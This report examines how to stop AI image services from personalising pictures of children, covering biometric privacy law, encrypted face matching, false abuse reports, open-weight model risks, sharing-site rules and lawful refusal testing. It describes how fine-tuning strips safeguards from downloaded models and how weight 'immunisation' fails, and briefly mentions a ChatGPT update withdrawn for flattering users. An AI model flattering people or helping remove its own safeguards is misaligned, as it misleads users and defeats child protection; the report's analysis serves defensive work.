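The complaint behind Spain's fine against Yoti was about recognising users by comparing their selfies with a stored template, not about estimating their age, according to Biometric Update's *Spain's AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations*. More than half of the fine, €500,000, was for processing those templates without a valid legal basis. Yoti argued that it was authenticating users rather than identifying them. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, had once accepted that distinction but began to reconsider it in a 2022 report, according to Taylor Wessing's *Spanish supervisory authority's approach to biometrics*.

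The trade association AVPA objects that the decision in effect requires companies to offer an alternative to face matching, such as a PIN, which a teenager can borrow from an adult. Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator's biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme* adds that the case is now before the Spanish courts. AVPA's objection has some force for parental consent, because a 15-year-old who knows her mother's PIN could approve her own request.

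Checking faces in photos against a list of children raises a harder problem, because other people in the photos, such as a school friend or an aunt, have not consented. In *Bridges* (2019), a case about police cameras in Cardiff, the High Court held that the police processed sensitive biometric data of everyone they scanned, including passers-by who were not on the watchlist and whose data they deleted almost at once. The claimant later won on appeal on other grounds. If the same reasoning applies to a photo service, a parent's consent covers only the listed child, and the provider needs another legal justification for scanning everyone else.

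The EU's AI Act bans building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage. A list that parents join voluntarily is outside this ban, and a list of named child actors probably is too. The Act also classes systems as high-risk if they search a database to identify people without those people's active involvement, but not if they only confirm a claimed identity. Searching uploads for listed children seems to be high-risk under this rule. Age estimation is less clearly high-risk. The Act's recitals mention age as one category into which software may sort people, but the high-risk list covers only sensitive or protected characteristics, and the Act makes an exception for features that are a necessary part of another service.

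### Illinois and the right to sue

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) lets people sue companies directly. Before scanning someone's face geometry, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. A parent can sign for a child. The state's Supreme Court let a mother sue an amusement park that had scanned her son's thumbprint, even though she had not shown actual harm (Fortune, 2019).

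Biometric Update's *BIPA damage limitation applies retroactively to pending class actions* reports that courts now count damages per person rather than per scan, up to $5,000 each. A provider that searched the faces of 100,000 Illinois residents without releases could still owe up to $500 million if a court held that the law covered those searches.

In the closest precedent, friends uploaded photos to Facebook of a man who had never used it. Facebook's software cropped his face, converted it into a string of numbers called a face signature, compared the signature with the templates of the uploader's friends, and then deleted it. A lower court had thought it absurd to require consent from strangers. Nelson (2024), in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the law does protect people who have no relationship with the company. Facebook still won, because the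 court read the law as covering only data that can identify a person, and the evidence showed that face signatures could not. The plaintiff argued that the signatures could predict age and gender, but the court answered, in a passage quoted in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (Goldman, 2024), that age and gender do not identify a person, even in combination.

That reasoning strongly favours an age check that stores no data. It also supports a list search for strangers, because the provider has no template that would identify them. It would not apply to the listed girl, because the search is meant to identify her, but her parents can sign a release when she enrols.

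Several legal questions remain open. The appeals court in *Zellmer* was a federal court predicting how Illinois judges would read their own law. Trial courts have reached mixed results on software that analyses faces without recognising them, such as passport-photo checkers, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024). Hash matching looks safer, since a plaintiff failed to show that the hashes X computed from uploaded pictures involved scans of facial geometry, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*. Checking identity documents looks riskier, since a claim over face scans at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance survived an early attempt to dismiss it. Goldman, in *Do Mandatory Age Verification Laws Conflict with Biometric Privacy Laws?*, warns that one state may come to require age checks that another restricts.

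### The American children's privacy rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces COPPA, which requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. That information already included photos of the child, and the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) added face templates. The draft would have covered any data derived from a face, but the agency removed that wording because it might include data that cannot identify anyone. An age estimated from a child's face is therefore not a biometric identifier under the rule.

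COPPA covers only what a service collects from children. FTC staff have confirmed in guidance that an adult who uploads photos of children to a general-audience site does not trigger the rule. It therefore does not cover a father's birthday photo uploaded there, regardless of how many nine-year-olds the photo shows. A service aimed mainly at children must instead assume that the person uploading is a child.

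Companies asked for an exception for biometric data that they delete promptly, partly so they could check ages. Opponents replied that nobody could easily verify the deletion. State attorneys general added that even brief storage exposes data to attack. The FTC refused the exception, saying the benefit of protecting such sensitive data outweighed the burden on companies.

Ten months later the FTC partly reversed course. In its policy statement *COPPA*, it promised not to act against most services that collect children's data without parental consent if they do so only to determine a user's age. To qualify, services must use the data for nothing else, delete it promptly, secure it, tell parents and children about the practice, and choose a method likely to be reasonably accurate. White's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* dates the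 announcement to 25 February 2026.

The agency can withdraw its promise, which does not change the rule. The promise also refers to the age of the user, so it may not cover friends who appear in a group photo that a child uploads. If a general-audience service learns from its check that a user is 11, the service has the "actual knowledge" that makes the rest of COPPA apply.

### Collecting children's faces to protect them

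A mother who wants to keep her son's face out of AI pictures has to give a template of his face to a company that makes such pictures, or to someone working for it. A list of these templates becomes more valuable to a thief as it protects more children. People can change passwords after a breach, but the FTC notes that biometric data could identify a child for life. A list of only the children at particular risk is smaller but more sensitive, because it may include a girl whose family is hiding from a violent relative.

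Opinion does not divide neatly between privacy groups and child-safety groups. In comments to the FTC, a coalition of children's advocates opposed unnecessary biometric collection for profiling and advertising, while an organisation that certifies COPPA compliance supported the temporary use of face images to check age or consent. According to Taylor Wessing, the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advises against using biometric data to identify people, especially children, in age checks. Supporters of matching can fairly argue that a child whose face appears in abusive pictures has also lost privacy, and that doing nothing leaves control over the child's face with whoever has the photo.

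Engineers have proposed four ways to reduce the conflict.

**Processing on the user's device** has the clearest legal benefit. In August 2026, the court in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (FindLaw) ruled that Samsung did not control, and so had not collected, face templates that its photo app kept on customers' phones. The court did not decide whether the templates were biometric identifiers. Similarly, under FTC staff guidance, an app doesn't collect a photo that never leaves the device. The father's phone could estimate the ages of the people in the birthday photo and refuse it before upload, so the provider would never receive it. But a provider cannot fully trust software on a device that the user controls, so it would have to check accepted photos again on its own servers.

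Immediate deletion works well for age estimates and for the templates of people who aren't on the list. It can't protect the list itself, which the provider has to keep. It also makes appeals harder, because nobody can later see why the software refused a photo. Instead of keeping every refused photo, a provider could ask users who appeal to submit the photo again.

**Encrypted matching** lets a server compare templates without decrypting them. *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Boddeti, 2018) describes a method that compares two encrypted templates in about a hundredth of a second with little loss of accuracy. At that speed, checking one face against a list of 100,000 children would take about 17 minutes. Engelsma, Jain and Boddeti later searched 100 million encrypted templates in 500 seconds, or about half a second for 100,000 if the time falls in proportion, so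 the method is becoming practical. Encryption protects a stolen list unless the thief also gets the key. However, someone must still hold that key, and the service still learns that a face matched.

**Independent custody** would keep the list away from companies that profit from images. It already works for known abuse pictures, since OpenAI directs developers to hash lists held by NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation. NCMEC's Take It Down service goes further by computing the hash on the young person's own device, so the picture never leaves it. But face templates are much more dangerous to hold than hashes, because a template can be used to find a child in any photo, not just copies of one picture. The custodian would also see every face that providers sent for checking, unless the searches were encrypted as well.

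### Costs to people who did nothing wrong

The friend and the aunt in the birthday photo have no account with the provider, no notice of the check and no easy way to object. The same is true when their photos are used for personalisation. PhotoWorkout's *Google Photos Now Makes AI Images From Your Library, Kids Included* (2026) describes a feature that generates pictures from a user's own photo library, which Google has already sorted by face. The account holder chooses to turn it on, but the four-year-olds and party guests in the library do not. A check seems justified if it analyses their faces briefly to refuse the picture, but not if it stores their face templates.

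The burden of proving age falls mostly on young adults. If the service asked for a passport from everyone whose estimated age fell below its threshold, a higher threshold would mean collecting more passports. The EDPB's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) recommends offering alternatives to people who cannot or do not want to use a particular method. It also describes a system in which an outside company checks someone's age and gives them a token, so that the service learns only that the person is over the threshold. A token would work for the aunt if she enrolled her own likeness, but it wouldn't help with the birthday photo, because someone else is uploading it.

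The most serious mistake is to treat an innocent family photo as abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes supplementing hash matching with a classifier, made by the child-safety organisation Thorn, to find new material. Trained staff review content only after a classifier flags it. When OpenAI reports CSAM to NCMEC, it also bans the account immediately. It advises developers to include details such as IP addresses and device identifiers in their reports, and US law requires companies to preserve what they have reported for a year. OpenAI does not say how many flagged uploads turn out to be innocent.

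Hill (2022), in the New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*, described the best-known case of such an error. A San Francisco father photographed his son's infection because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his emails, contacts and family photos. Hill found a second father, in Houston, with a very similar story.

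Figures on such errors are scarce. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2022 that Irish police had received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. The police confirmed about a fifth as abuse material and found that 471, or 11%, were not. Those referrals came from many kinds of online service, so they do not give an error rate for image generators. The police had also kept personal data about people they had cleared, so data from a false report can remain on file after the company's own records are gone.

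Even a very accurate classifier will make such mistakes on a large service. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 innocent photos, a service that received a million family photos a day would send 100 of them to reviewers. The review is an intrusion, because a stranger looks at a child in the bath, but reporting those families without a review would be much worse. Apple proposed to reduce the problem by waiting for about 30 matches with known abuse images before anyone could examine an account. This would have protected innocent parents, but it would also have delayed help for a child who appeared in the first picture. Apple dropped the plan in 2022, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other privacy groups warned that governments could push the company to search for other material. The Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, later campaigned for Apple to detect abuse images.

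### Deciding whether another check is worth it

The EDPB expects safety measures to be effective and the least intrusive available. In its example, a service would fail this test by checking every user's age even though all its content is suitable for children. A provider can apply the test to an extra check by estimating how many more minors it would protect and how many lasting records it would create.

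Suppose a service receives a million photos a month, of which 50,000 show minors, and its age filter misses 5,000 of those. The table compares four additions, assuming that a matcher recognises 95% of listed children, as in the earlier examples.

| Extra check | Additional photos of minors stopped each month | Lasting records |
|---|---|---|
| Second age estimator that catches a fifth of the misses | 1,000 | None |
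| List of 100,000 children, who appear in one in 50 of the missed photos | 95 | 100,000 templates |
| List of 500 17-year-olds whom classmates have already targeted | 380 | 500 templates |
| Identity documents from parents who want an exception | 0 | 4,500 consent records a month |

The third row assumes that users upload each teenager's photo twice a month and that the age filter misses 40% of those photos. The fourth assumes that one in ten of the 45,000 correct refusals leads a parent to apply.

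The second age estimator is the obvious first choice. Of the two lists, only the short one looks defensible, because it stores fewer than two children's templates for each additional photo it stops in a month, while the long one stores more than 1,000. Both lists also require the service to briefly hold a template of every other face it searches, which the provider should count separately because the law may treat this as identification. The document check stops no additional photos, so a provider should not present it as child protection. It does give families pictures they would otherwise not get, and the provider should weigh that benefit against the documents it collects.

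A provider should write down this comparison before it switches the check on. Spain fined the airport operator Aena just over €10 million for introducing face recognition without a valid impact assessment and without justifying the need for it, according to TodoAlicante (2025). The comparison should include a date for replacing the estimates with measured results. If the short list turns out to stop 10 photos a month rather than 380, the provider should delete it.

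## Why refusals do not hold for open-weight models

A company that hosts an image model can check for photos of children and refuse them because every photo has to reach its servers first. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer without this check, and can train it further on photos of a child who wasn't in its original training data. Developers, sharing sites and payment firms can still make this harder. Refusals by hosted services are still worthwhile because many of the people they stop probably never get the picture another way.

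### What a download leaves behind

Age filters, prompt checks and lists of protected faces run before or after the image model and are not part of its weights. A developer can include a filter with the download, and an honest business building on the model may well keep it. But anyone who has the model can easily switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

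Some developers also train the model not to generate certain images. This safeguard is included in the weights that users download, but a user can undo it by training the model further. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can remove any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this difficult.

Fine-tuning a model to depict a particular person often produces a small add-on file, which people can share separately from the original model.

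The developer also loses the chance to correct a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively and restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with a model that people had already downloaded.

### Training a model without children

Developers could try to prevent abuse earlier by keeping pictures of children out of the training data. Thorn and the technology nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend removing them from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, because a model trained on both may combine them. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations.

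Creţu and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They trained image models on two public datasets, one with 2.3 million web pictures and one with 34.3 million pictures containing faces. For each dataset, they trained one model on everything and another on what remained after removing the pictures their most sensitive detector flagged as showing children. Since they could not lawfully or ethically generate abuse material, they asked the models for a child wearing glasses, which also requires a model to combine two ideas.

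Removing children from the training data made these pictures only slightly harder to produce from prompts. The filtered models needed 12 attempts on one dataset and 9 on the other to reach a 95% chance of producing one, so about 22% to 31% of single attempts succeeded. The children's average apparent age rose from about 7 to about 15, which could matter for the youngest children, but 15-year-olds are still minors.

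Further training on ordinary pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection. The filtered models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, although the children still looked about three years older.

For personalisation, the filtering made no significant difference. Creţu and colleagues chose three child actors, aged 8 to 10, who became famous after the datasets were collected, so the models had no more information about them than about an ordinary schoolchild. They trained filtered and unfiltered models on photos of each actor and had five internal raters judge the results, because they thought it unethical to show the pictures to outsiders without the children's consent. The raters were about as confident with the filtered models as with the unfiltered ones that the pictures showed the right child and that the child was wearing glasses.

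With only ten pictures per child from each model, a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But the likeness estimates were slightly higher for the filtered models, so they don't suggest that filtering gave any protection. This is probably because photos of the child supply the information that the filter removed.

A perfect filter would not solve this problem either. To simulate one, the researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after they trained the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 results showed the character wearing glasses.

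The filtering also affected pictures that had nothing to do with abuse. On the dataset of faces, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures had contained children. Pictures of women more often looked like paintings, and on both datasets mothers looked older. A detector that wrongly removed fewer pictures of adults fixed some of these problems but caused others.

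The study has important limits. The models were small and used a design from 2022, while commercial developers train on billions of pictures. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective for larger models, because the same detector would miss more pictures of children. They also trained only the part of each model that generates images, and reused ready-made parts that may already have encoded the idea of a child. Adding glasses to a picture is simpler than adding sexual content, so the exact number of attempts may not carry over to abuse material.

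The researchers conclude that removing children from the training data offers limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight ones. The second conclusion applies to anyone willing to retrain a model, but we can't tell from it how many people are willing.

### Choices developers make before release

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares three generations of one open-weight image model by counting the altered versions of each that users had shared on a popular site.

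| Generation | Adult content in the training data | Altered versions tagged as adult | Per 100 other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 49 |
| Second | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| Third | Not disclosed, but probably included again | 19,015 | 69 |

The number of adult versions fell by 99.5% in the second generation, mostly because few people built anything on it. Judging by the ratio of adult versions to others, there were only about 900 non-adult versions, compared with roughly 76,000 for the first generation. Relative to other versions, adult ones fell by about 60%. Users complained that the second generation was poor at sexual content, celebrities and artists' styles, and many could keep using the first.

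Filtering helps most when no unfiltered model of similar quality is already available. It can be unpopular, and the developer appears to have reversed its decision after the backlash. These counts cover adult content in general, not pictures of children.

Few developers say what safeguards they use. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular families of open-weight video models and found only two whose developers had mentioned filtering sexual content, one of them in an email. No developer reported testing whether its safeguards survived fine-tuning. Some may have taken precautions without publishing them, but outsiders cannot tell. A developer can host a model before releasing the weights, so that it can watch for misuse while it can still make changes.

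### Weights that resist alteration

Researchers have tried to "immunise" models by changing their weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning works poorly. *GIFT* (2025) describes one method for image models. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the protected model resisted prolonged training on sexual content and could still learn harmless subjects.

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four other methods lost much of their protection, and in many cases nearly all of it, against attacks their designers had not anticipated. The main tests used artists' styles and image classification rather than faces, and did not include the method in *GIFT*. *TamperBench* (2026) found that current defences for language models also largely failed under systematic testing.

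Creţu and colleagues propose that altering a protected model should take about as much effort as training a new one. None of these methods comes close to that standard. Immunisation also requires developers to specify in advance what the model must not learn. They can specify sexual content, but they cannot list every child's face, and a model that could not learn any new face would be useless to an adult who wanted pictures of themselves.

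Families could instead alter photos before posting them. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) describes software that adds a faint pattern to a picture so that a model trained on it fails to reproduce the person. This might protect a parent's new posts, but not old ones or a photo that a classmate takes at school.

### Rules on model-sharing sites

Someone who cannot train a model may be able to download one that another person has trained. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, found 34,439 models labelled "celebrity" on the sharing site Civitai by December 2024. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. The label was used loosely, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a smaller set that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of the models of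 real people depicted women.

Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic minors. Civitai had banned them and said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-generated CSAM. Its rules on adults mostly covered the example pictures shown beside a model, so a model of an actress could stay online if its examples were not sexual. This contrast suggests that a clear ban works better when the site enforces it before anyone complains. Enforcement could also focus on a few uploaders, since one account had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models.

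A search by label can miss models of children. Kamachee and colleagues cite later reports that another large host carried models of celebrities made from pictures taken when the celebrities were minors.

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people after new regulation and pressure from payment firms. Users organised to save more than 5,000 of the models, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, and upload them to another host. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Nobody knows how many others people kept privately, but the ban made most of the collection harder for casual visitors to find.

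Two later studies also counted models of real people, but each looked in a different place.

| Study | Where it looked | Models of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | One sharing site, by label, to December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight sites, by keywords for harmful uses, to May 2026 | 935 |
| *From Celebrities to Anyone* | Models for sexual images, shared on one forum | 864 |

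*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) included only models that their makers openly advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict, while Hawkins and colleagues counted every model with the celebrity label. The smaller numbers therefore do not show that the ban removed 97% of the models.

The later studies give better evidence of what happens after a model is removed. Wang and colleagues found that sites had copied about 41% of the harmful models from one another, and that 12% were still available after their original host had banned them. In *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), nearly all the models shared on the forum came through one archive, and 63% of those had disappeared from their original site at least once. The 63% figure is probably higher because forum users have most reason to share links to models that are hard to find elsewhere.

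Removal works best before others have copied the file, so a site should check a model when someone uploads it. Sites could also tell one another what they have removed. Neither measure helps a pupil whose classmate trains a model of them at home and never uploads it. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a forum user who claimed to have made models of every girl they knew, none of which would appear in counts of publicly shared models.

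### Training services, app stores and payment firms

Many people fine-tune models on websites rather than on their own computers. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 add-on models on its site in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Such a site receives the training photos, so it can estimate ages and refuse a set that shows a child, just as a hosted image service can. It can also ask for a live selfie from an adult who wants a model of their own face.

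A training service has to check the age of the person in the photos before training starts, because a user who downloads the finished file can generate images without the service. Checking several photos of the same teenager won't necessarily correct a wrong age estimate. There is little evidence on how well training services check photos, but the large number of models suggests that good checks could reach many users.

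App stores and payment firms have influence over businesses that make the process even easier. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found more than 100 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that digitally undress people. They also studied six Reddit communities devoted to adult AI content. Of 17,386 people who posted there, 1,543 mentioned one of these commercial services, and two-thirds of those also posted a referral link, which could earn them credits.

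When the most-mentioned service changed its terms to let it cancel such rewards, mentions of it fell sharply. Some users moved to alternatives, and the timing alone does not prove that the new terms caused the fall. But a business that depends on paid credits and advertising is vulnerable to losing either. The ban on Civitai is the clearest example of payment firms' influence. Pressure from these firms can also hurt lawful adult services, so the firms should publish their rules and let businesses appeal.

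### Laws aimed at the tools

Most laws on AI imagery punish people who make or share illegal pictures. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the US Take It Down Act doesn't cover people who supply the models or teach others to use them. Forum users knew about the Act and often dismissed it, partly because they had not heard of any arrests. More than 95% of the posts on the main forum had no lasting username, which makes users hard to pursue.

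A law can hold developers responsible. Arkansas's Act 827, enacted in April 2025, allows the state's attorney general to sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards". The EU's ban on systems that produce CSAM takes a similar approach.

Reasonable care is harder to define for a model that anyone can alter. A removable filter is weak evidence of care, because the developer knows that users can switch it off. A court could ask whether the developer filtered its training data, tested the model after fine-tuning and considered offering hosted access before releasing the weights. The case is much simpler against someone who sells a model for making sexual pictures of a particular schoolgirl.

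### Whether hosted refusals still matter

Some people argue that refusals by hosted services are pointless because anyone refused will use an open model instead, so the refusals only frustrate honest parents. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. A refusal by ChatGPT will do little to stop people who seek this material. Creţu and colleagues warn that these people are highly motivated, already break the law and may share costs and knowledge.

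Refusals by hosted services are still useful unless nearly everyone they stop succeeds elsewhere. Suppose a service refuses 1,000 people who want to humiliate a child, 300 of them look for another tool, and 150 get their picture. The refusal has stopped the other 850. These numbers are invented, and no study cited here measures the real ones, but there is evidence about how easily people find a substitute.

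On the main forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied, users asked others to generate a picture 17,702 times. Only 62 of those requests (0.4%) received one in a public reply. Some users may have received pictures privately, and the software that labelled the posts missed some cases. Even if it had missed nine in ten of the successful requests, the rate would still be below 4%. So having skilled users on a forum does not mean that everyone else gets the pictures they ask for.

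People who lack the skill can learn it. Of the 172 users with persistent names who posted generated pictures, 71 had started in other roles, and 40 of those had first interacted with someone who taught or shared resources. Commercial apps require even less skill. Medeiros and colleagues note that nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported pupils using undressing tools on classmates since 2023. A large company's refusal loses much of its benefit if the pupil can get a substitute from an app store.

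The Grok episode is strong evidence that ease of use affects how many pictures people make. Capable open-weight image models had been available for more than three years when Grok's output rose about fourteenfold in nine days. If those models had already satisfied the demand, adding a button to a social network would not have caused such a large increase. Even on the forum, where users preferred tools they could run themselves, Grok accounted for 12.9% of mentions of models, slightly more than a leading open-weight family at 11.7%. Mentions don't prove use, but they show that people with access to open models were still interested in a permissive hosted one.

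Requests to hosted services also leave a record. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 30,000 reports of users trying to generate CSAM, according to Medeiros and colleagues. When someone runs a model on a home computer, nobody else sees the requests, so nobody can report them. If a hosted service only refuses a serious attempt, the person can move to an open model without ever being reported. This is a reason for services to report such attempts as well as refuse them.

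Research on piracy supports the same conclusion. Kamachee and colleagues cite a finding that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find copies. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants to humiliate a classmate has no lawful substitute and may search for longer.

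There is little direct evidence of displacement. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in forum posts about models and other tools in July and August 2025, and suggest that Civitai's ban in May may have caused it. But their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no earlier baseline for comparison.

People who are refused are probably least likely to switch to another tool when they want non-sexual pictures, which a refusal to personalise minors also covers. The forums and apps in these studies exist for sexual images, and their users have a strong reason to keep looking. A pupil who wants a quick fake video of a classmate insulting a teacher may lose interest if the first two apps refuse.

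## Testing whether the refusal works

Testers may not create or hold CSAM, even to find out whether a filter would stop it. They can still test a refusal to personalise images to real minors, because that rule also forbids innocent pictures. For example, a tester can ask a service for a picture of a real 15-year-old skiing, and if the filter fails, the service produces only an ordinary skiing picture.

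### Britain's authorised testers

Testers usually check a filter by sending a forbidden request and seeing what comes back. If a CSAM filter failed this test, the tester would possess an illegal image, and even asking for one may be a criminal attempt.

One of the narrow exceptions in British law is section 1B of the Protection of Children Act 1978, *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, which gives people accused of making such an image a defence if they prove that they had to make it to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company could argue that its safety test prevents crime, but it would have to do so as a defendant. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, accepts that the law blocks companies from this kind of testing or exposes them to serious legal risk. Developers therefore can't confirm that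 their safeguards work.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence for testers. That power took effect on 29 June 2026, but the defence will protect a tester only after ministers write regulations, Parliament approves them, and ministers authorise that tester. No such regulations appear to exist yet, so a company without an authorisation should assume it has no new defence.

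Authorised testers could check whether a system can produce prohibited images, or whether someone built or altered it to do so. Their legal defence could cover making and possessing indecent images of children, and creating intimate deepfakes of adults. Ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine, charge fees, and withdraw the authorisation.

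The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The government's AI Security Institute expects ministers to authorise only a few organisations. According to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the institute is helping to design conditions to stop images from leaking and protect testers' wellbeing. Most companies that personalise photos will probably never be authorised.

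### The position in the United States

Testers in the United States had no comparable protection when the Grok episode began. In January 2026, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University's AI institute, urged Congress to hold immediate hearings on a safe harbour, a rule that would shield testers from prosecution if they met certain conditions (Stanford HAI, *Riana Pfefferkorn*). She argues that the law doesn't properly separate well-meaning testers from malicious users, which frightens companies away from testing (quoted in Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*). Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes Stanford research that recommends the same change. OpenAI also asks state legislatures for a safe harbour in its *Child Protection Blueprint*, so it evidently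 doesn't consider existing state laws enough.

Testers can't avoid the problem by using an invented child. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that federal statute section 1466A covers computer-generated images of minors in sexually explicit conduct if the images are legally obscene, even if no real child exists.

A safe harbour could protect any company that met its conditions, including a small one, but someone caught with abuse images might claim to have been testing a model. Britain's system of named testers makes that excuse much harder to use, but it will leave out most small firms. Pixel Envy argues that legal protection helps only if a company wants a safer model, and the blog's author isn't convinced that xAI does.

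### What harmless requests can test

If a provider refuses to personalise images to any real minor, testers can check that rule directly with harmless requests, without ever having to look at abusive material. The provider's system should refuse the ski slope request, and any other response counts as a failure.

A provider that allows harmless edits of children's photos learns much less from the same request, because its service should accept it. The provider has to check inside the system whether the filter labelled the person as a minor, which outside testers can't do. It can test its nudity filter separately, with adults who have agreed to take part, and then infer how the two parts would work together. AISI calls such indirect methods imperfect, and they can miss cases where the person is correctly labelled as a minor but another part of the software ignores the label.

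Testers should not use a volunteer's childhood photo in any sexual request, even if the volunteer is now 30 and agrees, because US federal law still treats the person in that photo as an identifiable minor.

A harmless request can still produce an illegal picture if the model malfunctions, so testers need a written procedure before they begin. If this happens, they should stop the test, make no copies and follow the reporting steps that the organisation's lawyers have approved.

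### Where to find the photos

Testers need photos of people whose ages they know, and each lawful source has a weakness.

| Source | Evidence of age | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' own childhood photos | Date of birth and a dated photo | Comparing one person before and after 18 | Older photos may not look like current uploads |
| Licensed photos of minors | Documents that an agency has checked | Recent photos of children of every age | Professional lighting and poses make faces easier to judge |
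| Synthetic faces | None | Checking the effect of small changes to a picture | No true age, so they can't measure misses near 18 |

Adults' childhood photos are the best starting point, because the person in the picture can agree to the test. A scanned print from 1985 has faded colours and dated clothing, which may affect the filter's result. Volunteers in their early twenties largely avoid this problem for the ages hardest to judge. Someone aged 20 in December 2026 was 16 in 2022 and probably has plenty of phone photos from that year. Their primary school photos will be older and often of worse quality.

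Testers should check when each photo was taken, because people misremember. A volunteer could already have been 18 in a photo she labels "about 17", and the tester would then count a correct decision as a miss. The file's date or a known event, such as a school dance, gives better evidence. Volunteers also tend to send photos they like, so testers should ask for ten and pick from them at random. Testers should crop out any friends who haven't agreed.

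**Licensed photos** can show present-day children in current clothes. The licence has to cover uploading the photo to an AI service, which many standard model releases won't mention, and an older child should agree as well as the parent. If the filter's developers trained it on pictures from the same agency, it will do better on the test than on photos that users upload. A leak of the test pictures could harm these children while they are still minors, so testers should settle how long the service will keep the pictures before uploading any.

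**Synthetic faces** are easy to produce, and testers can change the lighting or pose while keeping the face the same. But a generator asked for a 17-year-old draws what it learned to associate with that age from its training captions. If the filter then classifies the face as an adult, testers can't show whether the generator or the filter is wrong. The generator may also have copied a real child too closely. And a rule that protects only real minors doesn't forbid personalising an image to a synthetic face, so testers would have to decide whether a refusal is correct before counting it. Synthetic faces can help testers spot changes in behaviour between versions, but can't establish how many real teenagers the filter misses.

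### Running the test

Before running the test, the testers write down the expected decision for every combination of photo and request. Otherwise they will be tempted to excuse wrong decisions once they see the results. The list should cover borderline cases, such as a photo taken on someone's eighteenth birthday or a family group with one teenager at the back.

The testers then pair each minor with a similar adult, ideally the same person a few years later, because sex, skin tone and face shape stay nearly the same. In a hypothetical test, 300 volunteers each supply one photo from age 16 and one from age 20, and the testers send the same request with each photo. The results might look like this.

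| | Photo at 20 accepted | Photo at 20 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Photo at 16 refused | 120 people | 150 people |
| Photo at 16 accepted | 27 people | 3 people |

The filter refused 270 of the 300 photos of 16-year-olds, a recall of 90%. But it correctly refused the photo at 16 and accepted the photo at 20 for only 120 volunteers, or 40%. It refused both photos for another 150, or half. A provider that published only the recall figure would hide how often the filter refuses adults.

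The volunteers should cover every age from early childhood to the mid-twenties, with extra people close to 18, and a wide range of skin tones among both sexes. The photos should also vary in quality, pose and number of people. Testing every combination is impractical, because six age groups, two sexes, six skin tones, three levels of quality and three poses already make 648 combinations, not counting group photos. It is easier to balance the volunteers by age, sex and skin tone, and then make a few versions of each person's photo that differ in one respect, such as size or brightness. If the filter refuses the clear version and accepts the dark one, the testers know that the change in brightness caused the miss.

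Group photos need their own test set. Each photo should include at least one minor, sometimes in the centre and sometimes at the edge, and a matching set should show only adults. A refusal counts as correct if anyone in the picture is under 18, but testers should check, where they can, that the filter detected the right person. In a wedding photo, for example, it might miss the flower girl and refuse only because it mistook the 25-year-old bride for a teenager.

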